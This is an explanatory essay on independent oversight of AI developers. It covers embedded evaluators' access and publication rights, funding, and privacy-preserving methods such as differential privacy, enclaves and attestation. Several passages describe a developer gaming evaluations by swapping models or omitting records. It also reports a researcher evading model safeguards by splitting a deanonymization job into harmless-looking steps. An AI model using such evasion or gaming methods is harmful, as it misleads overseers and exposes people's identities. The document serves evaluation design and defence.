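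The harder disagreements are about information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. A person who knew about the developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap could lead to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details might have been useful to competitors, but they could also have helped readers understand why the agents behaved as they did.

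*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites sources who said both developers wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked.

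OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. It had treated Wijk and colleagues in broadly the same way.

A right to approve reports gives a developer much more control than a right to remove specific secrets. If the developer can remove only those secrets, and the evaluators can say whether the cuts matter, readers know when to be suspicious. Readers may never learn that a report exists if the developer can refuse to approve it. Anthropic's explanation for the temporary approval right is plausible, since new evaluators are more likely to misunderstand what they see. But if Anthropic had only a right to comment, the evaluators could get the same help and still decide whether to change anything.

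Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. These terms are much closer to what Amodei had promised. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the company already trusted it. A stricter test would be whether Anthropic gives the same freedom to an evaluator it does not know well, or to METR after a damaging report.

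### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work.

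Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its decision to pay Accenture is understandable, because somebody has to pay the first evaluators before a better system exists, but it gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

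In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it can hardly depend on one customer for its survival, but the managers of this project may depend heavily on Anthropic. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic sees that experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how organisations use the technology, but a report that frightened customers away from AI could hurt that business.

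If Anthropic treats Accenture as one of the new firms whose reports it must approve, it will choose the evaluator, pay it and control publication. METR has better publication terms, but Anthropic still chose METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators could check one another's conclusions if they can examine the same records and the company does not keep only the evaluators it likes.

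A shared fund would weaken the link between an evaluator's income and its findings. Developers could pay into the fund according to their revenue, and a separate board could choose the evaluators. Evaluators would then be more independent than under the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would let developers choose and pay their own licensed verifiers. The board would still need to be independent of the companies that contributed.

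Governments could also choose the evaluators or do the work themselves, but the evaluators would then depend on the government. The US government's AI testing centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An administration that wants to promote American AI, or to punish a company it dislikes, could have reasons to influence a result.

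In Europe, the Code of Practice already requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to their most capable models, but it does not specify who is independent enough to qualify. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help the AI Office work out independence and qualification requirements for these evaluators. Such requirements could limit which evaluators developers can choose without making officials carry out every evaluation.

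By November, Amodei was calling for a law on the most powerful models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for such a law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. A law could make these evaluators more like bank supervisors if it stopped developers from dismissing them and let someone else choose them. If it required only that each company have some evaluators, most of the current problems would remain.

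### What embedded evaluators could measure

The investigators at OpenAI studied agents in an internal test and did not measure how often a model fails its customers. The work announced for Anthropic's embedded evaluators is mainly about severe risks, training and safeguards. But the same kind of access could also fill important gaps in the evidence about ordinary failures.

An embedded evaluator could check the automatic grader behind OpenAI's published failure rates by reading the replies it flagged and counting the false alarms. Finding the failures that the grader missed would take longer. If it missed 12 failures in every 100,000 replies, the evaluator would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Giving the grader a set of replies with known failures and counting how many it caught would be much quicker, though those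 replies would have to resemble real ones.

The evaluator could also measure a failure that OpenAI did not count, such as bad medical advice, by defining what counts as dangerous and drawing a new random sample. If the developer kept that sample, another evaluator could later apply the same definition to it. The public might see only the definition, the sample size and the result, but it would no longer have to rely on the developer for all three.

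Employee-like access may not be enough for this. Anthropic generally does not allow its employees to read Claude conversations, so an evaluator with the same permissions could follow a new model's training and still be unable to open the exchange about the swollen calf. With zero data retention, Anthropic would normally have no transcript to open.

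## Privacy, trade secrets and ways to share evidence safely

Anthropic has good reasons to keep its own staff out of most Claude conversations, and stronger reasons to keep strangers out. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies paste in unreleased code. The patient who wrote about a sore calf wanted help from the hospital, and nobody asked them whether a researcher in another city could read the message.

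Deleting names might not be enough to protect people's privacy. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search identified the specific publication in six of them. Some of these publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless.

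Li notified Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured the largest group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which many people would take as a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills.

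*AgentDoxx* (2026) tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews, and a first pass found a high-confidence candidate for 124 (9.9 percent). These candidates were not confirmed, and different runs could produce different candidates for the same transcript.

The interviews asked people to describe their work in detail, so they are easier to trace than most chats. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested real conversations instead. The researchers hid who wrote recent conversations, then matched each one to the most similar older conversation whose writer they knew. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of people using coding agents, in a sample of about 30, and for up to about 10 percent of WildChat users. At the same matching setting, they also wrongly matched 10 percent of the users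 who had no older conversations in the data. Rewriting the text to remove names and quirks of style did little to prevent correct matches.

This attack requires older conversations with names attached, which a developer has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't. It therefore mainly casts doubt on developers' claims that their own logs are anonymous. An outsider would be more likely to identify someone by searching the web, as Li did, or by recognising an unusual detail.

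Extra copies can also leak. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that this revealed a breach or misuse, and that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three providers.

Developers also have secrets to protect. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists a model's architecture, its training methods, the way it generates answers and the details of its safeguards. Hidden instructions and raw reasoning can reveal some of these to a rival, and a record of what the filters let through would help anyone trying to get past them. A competitor could also train on a large collection of good answers.

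These are strong reasons not to publish transcripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold a statistic such as the 2 percent of messages that are late-night questions about medication, which identifies nobody. Evaluators can also learn a lot from records they can inspect but not take away, and even from records they never see.

### Published totals

The simplest option is for a developer to publish how many messages of each type it receives and how many of its answers to each type fail. OpenAI has published failure rates for twenty categories without exposing any conversations. Competitors might learn which markets are growing from each type's share of traffic, but using broad categories and delaying publication by a few months would remove most of that information's commercial value.

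An evaluator would have to trust the developer's definitions, the program that sorted the messages and the claim that the totals cover all the traffic. An error in any of these could go unnoticed, because the evaluator would have no way to check the totals from the totals alone.

Even totals can reveal private information about one person. Suppose the hospital publishes a running count of patients who have mentioned suicidal thoughts to the assistant. If the count rises from 41 to 42 on a day when only one new patient used the service, anyone who knows who that patient was can infer that they probably mentioned suicidal thoughts.

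### Totals with noise

*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to the results. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one record is in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the procedure that turns records into a published result, $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of records that differ by one conversation, and $E$ is any set of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, including a conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

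A standard method for a simple count is to add noise drawn from the Laplace distribution. The noise is usually close to zero but occasionally large. The chance that it exceeds $t$ in either direction is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so about 95 percent of the time it is within $3/\varepsilon$ of zero.

The hospital's assistant gives five dangerous answers in 100,000. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the noise will usually be no larger than 3. If it is −2, the hospital publishes 3 instead of 5 and understates the failure rate by 40 percent. The same noise would change the count of 2,000 late-night medication questions by only 0.1 percent.

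Publishing more results makes the problem worse. If the hospital publishes counts for twenty kinds of failure and one conversation could affect all of them, it has to divide $\varepsilon$ among them. Each count then gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, and the noise can reach 60. The count of five dangerous answers might appear as 50 or −40, while the count of 2,000 medication questions would still usually be accurate to within 3 percent.

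But the noise doesn't grow with the amount of traffic. At the same failure rate, a developer with 12 million messages would have about 600 dangerous answers, and noise of 60 would change that number by only a tenth. ChatGPT handles far more messages than that. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to withhold its overall failure rates, although it may be a good one for a single hospital or a rare group of patients. This definition protects each conversation separately, so protecting a patient who had ten of them would take about ten times as much noise.

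Urania, which Google researchers built, applies the method to summaries of what people discuss. Like Anthropic's Clio, it groups similar conversations and drops groups below a size threshold, but it adds noise to the group sizes first. For each conversation in a sample, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model then writes a summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations. Urania's privacy guarantee holds even if the model makes mistakes, whereas Clio relies partly on a model following instructions to leave out private details.

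Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images with its models, without researchers looking at individual images or conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, an attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data revealed very little. Graders also preferred some of Urania's summaries to those from a method without its privacy guarantee.

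The threshold is a serious drawback for an evaluator because it removes small groups, such as a handful of missed blood clots. *SHIP* (2026) also points out that summaries and keyword counts are often too coarse for detailed statistics and don't show how one attribute varies with another. They might show that people ask about medication and that people write at night, but not how many do both. SHIP produces structured results that can include such combinations, with the same kind of privacy guarantee.

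Differential privacy adds noise to limit what a result reveals about a person, but a developer can still leave out a month of unfavorable data before adding the noise.

### Sending the code to the records

An evaluator can send a program to the organisation that holds the records instead of asking for the records themselves. The holder first provides invented data in the same format, so that the evaluator can write and test the program. The holder then reviews the code, runs it on the real records and returns only the results. The review is necessary because a program could copy out every conversation.

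The non-profit OpenMined develops software for this called PySyft. *OpenMined*, a page on the UK government's website, describes a trial at the video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn. Four outside researchers queried the companies' logs of user interactions with their recommendation systems and received results. The software could add differential privacy automatically, or staff could do it by hand. Because the trial used real usage logs, it is closer to what the hospital's evaluator needs than most tests of AI models are.

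The method could also combine results from records that should not be pooled. An evaluator could send one program to 100 hospitals, and each would run it on its own transcripts and readmission records. Each hospital would return three numbers: how many patients asked about leg pain after surgery, how many of them the assistant reassured, and how many of those later had a clot. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a precedent, the MedPerf platform, which tests medical AI on data that never leaves the institution holding it.

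The evaluator can't see whether the holder ran the program on all the records, or even on the real ones. Honest mistakes are hard to catch too. If the invented data had no messages in Spanish and the program skips the Spanish messages in the real records, the result may still look normal.

### Reading rooms

Some questions, such as whether an automatic grader is right, require a person to read the conversations. In a supervised reading room, physical or virtual, evaluators can read records but take away only their notes or results, usually after the holder has checked them. The investigators who visited OpenAI worked under broadly similar limits.

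The main burden of reading rooms is the time they take from people. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) says existing approaches to outside research typically involve lengthy legal agreements, a secure facility or significant limits on the questions researchers can ask, which makes them hard to scale. Reading rooms also let at least one stranger see patients' information, so it makes sense to use them only for small samples and have programs do the counting.

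An evaluator in a reading room has to rely much less on the holder's word for what each record means, but still doesn't know what the holder left out. The holder may also be able to see which records the evaluator opens.

### Keeping the test from the developer

In a 2025 position paper, Bucknall and colleagues argue that most discussion of outside access has concerned developers' secrets, but that evaluators need secrecy too. Each side needs information that the other has reason to hide, which they call the problem of *mutual privacy*.

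If a test leaks into a model's training data, later scores may reflect memory rather than ability. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer that knows the scoring method can also raise the score without improving much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place. It also controls the model throughout, so it could provide one version for the test and sell another.

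Evaluators who use a developer's API send the developer their questions in readable form. The developer may promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't verify that. For this reason, the makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set. Some tests, such as those on cyberattacks, contain material that could be dangerous if it leaked.

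Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secret tests. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluators too, since a secret test may be a bad one. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators without publishing their questions. The second is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators. After an early audit, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators better information without seeing the tests. This reply is convincing for a fixed set of questions, but less so for an open-ended search for faults, where talking to an engineer may save weeks.

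The argument also applies to logs. A developer that reviews an evaluator's code before running it learns what faults the evaluator is looking for, such as missed clots. It could then fix that fault but not similar ones, or delay producing the records.

### Proof from hardware

A *secure enclave* can protect both sides' secrets. It is a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip could have. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. Before sending any data, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and check that its fingerprint matches the signed one.

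Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed an evaluation on this basis in *Attestable Audits*. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later ask for similar proof that an answer came from the model that got that score, so they could detect whether the developer had swapped models after the test.

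The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a compressed version of a small Llama 3.1 model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of running the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Compression also contributed to a lower score on one test, 51.4 percent instead of 58.9 percent.

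Newer graphics processors support enclaves directly, with an overhead of less than 5 percent. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The pilot used GPT-2, which had long been public, and a test with only five rows, so neither side was risking a secret.

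In August 2026, Google DeepMind took part in a double-blind evaluation of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model by 2026 standards. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their questions. The auditing institute AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google couldn't see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

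Each side could also hide parts of its code. The software checked that the hidden parts called only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave. In principle, the hospital's evaluator could use the same arrangement to run a secret grader on a developer's transcripts, but the two pilots used prepared questions rather than records of real use.

The evaluators still had to trust the chip makers. Some of the lowest-level software is closed-source, and the guarantee fails if a chip maker and the cloud provider work together. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google couldn't have read the questions without a chip maker's help or a security flaw, but using another company's cloud would have been more reassuring.

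Systems that use enclaves (also known as TEEs) can have serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in one that processes WhatsApp messages. Eight of them might have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. One of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected, apparently Phala, runs models only in enclaves. Checking such a system thoroughly also takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, and that review excluded the underlying enclave platform.

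According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference". The prototype would sign a model's outputs to show which weights produced them. These signatures would help detect swapped models, but they might not have revealed the misrouted Claude requests of August 2025 if the servers were using the same weights with different settings. A signature that also covered the settings could have shown the difference.

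### Whether the records are complete

An enclave can prove that a program ran on a particular file, but not that the file contains everything it should. If a developer leaves out 10,000 conversations and loads the rest, the attestation will still be valid. Every other form of access has the same weakness. Such omissions may be honest, since users delete chats and developers exclude customers who have opted out.

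The best check is a second record that the holder doesn't control. Moore caught the leak by planting messages, and an evaluator could similarly send 60 messages through ordinary accounts, then look for them in the developer's records. If the developer had left out 5 percent of conversations at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one planted message was missing.

Planting messages would not work against a developer that removed only its worst answers. If the developer deleted the five dangerous exchanges from the hospital's 100,000, all 60 planted messages would probably still be there. The evaluator would need to look for exchanges already known to have gone wrong, such as those behind patients' complaints, without telling the developer which ones.

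A developer could also publish a fingerprint of each day's records when the day ends, so that anyone who later received the records could tell whether they had changed. If each conversation had its own fingerprint, a conversation deleted by a user would leave a visible gap without revealing what it had contained. But the fingerprints could not reveal a conversation that the developer had never recorded.

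The hospital may also have reasons to leave things out, especially if it fears a lawsuit. Under zero data retention, it might hold the only transcripts, but the developer still counts requests for billing. If the developer charged for 100,000 requests and the hospital gave the evaluator transcripts of only 93,000, the evaluator would know to ask about the other 7,000.
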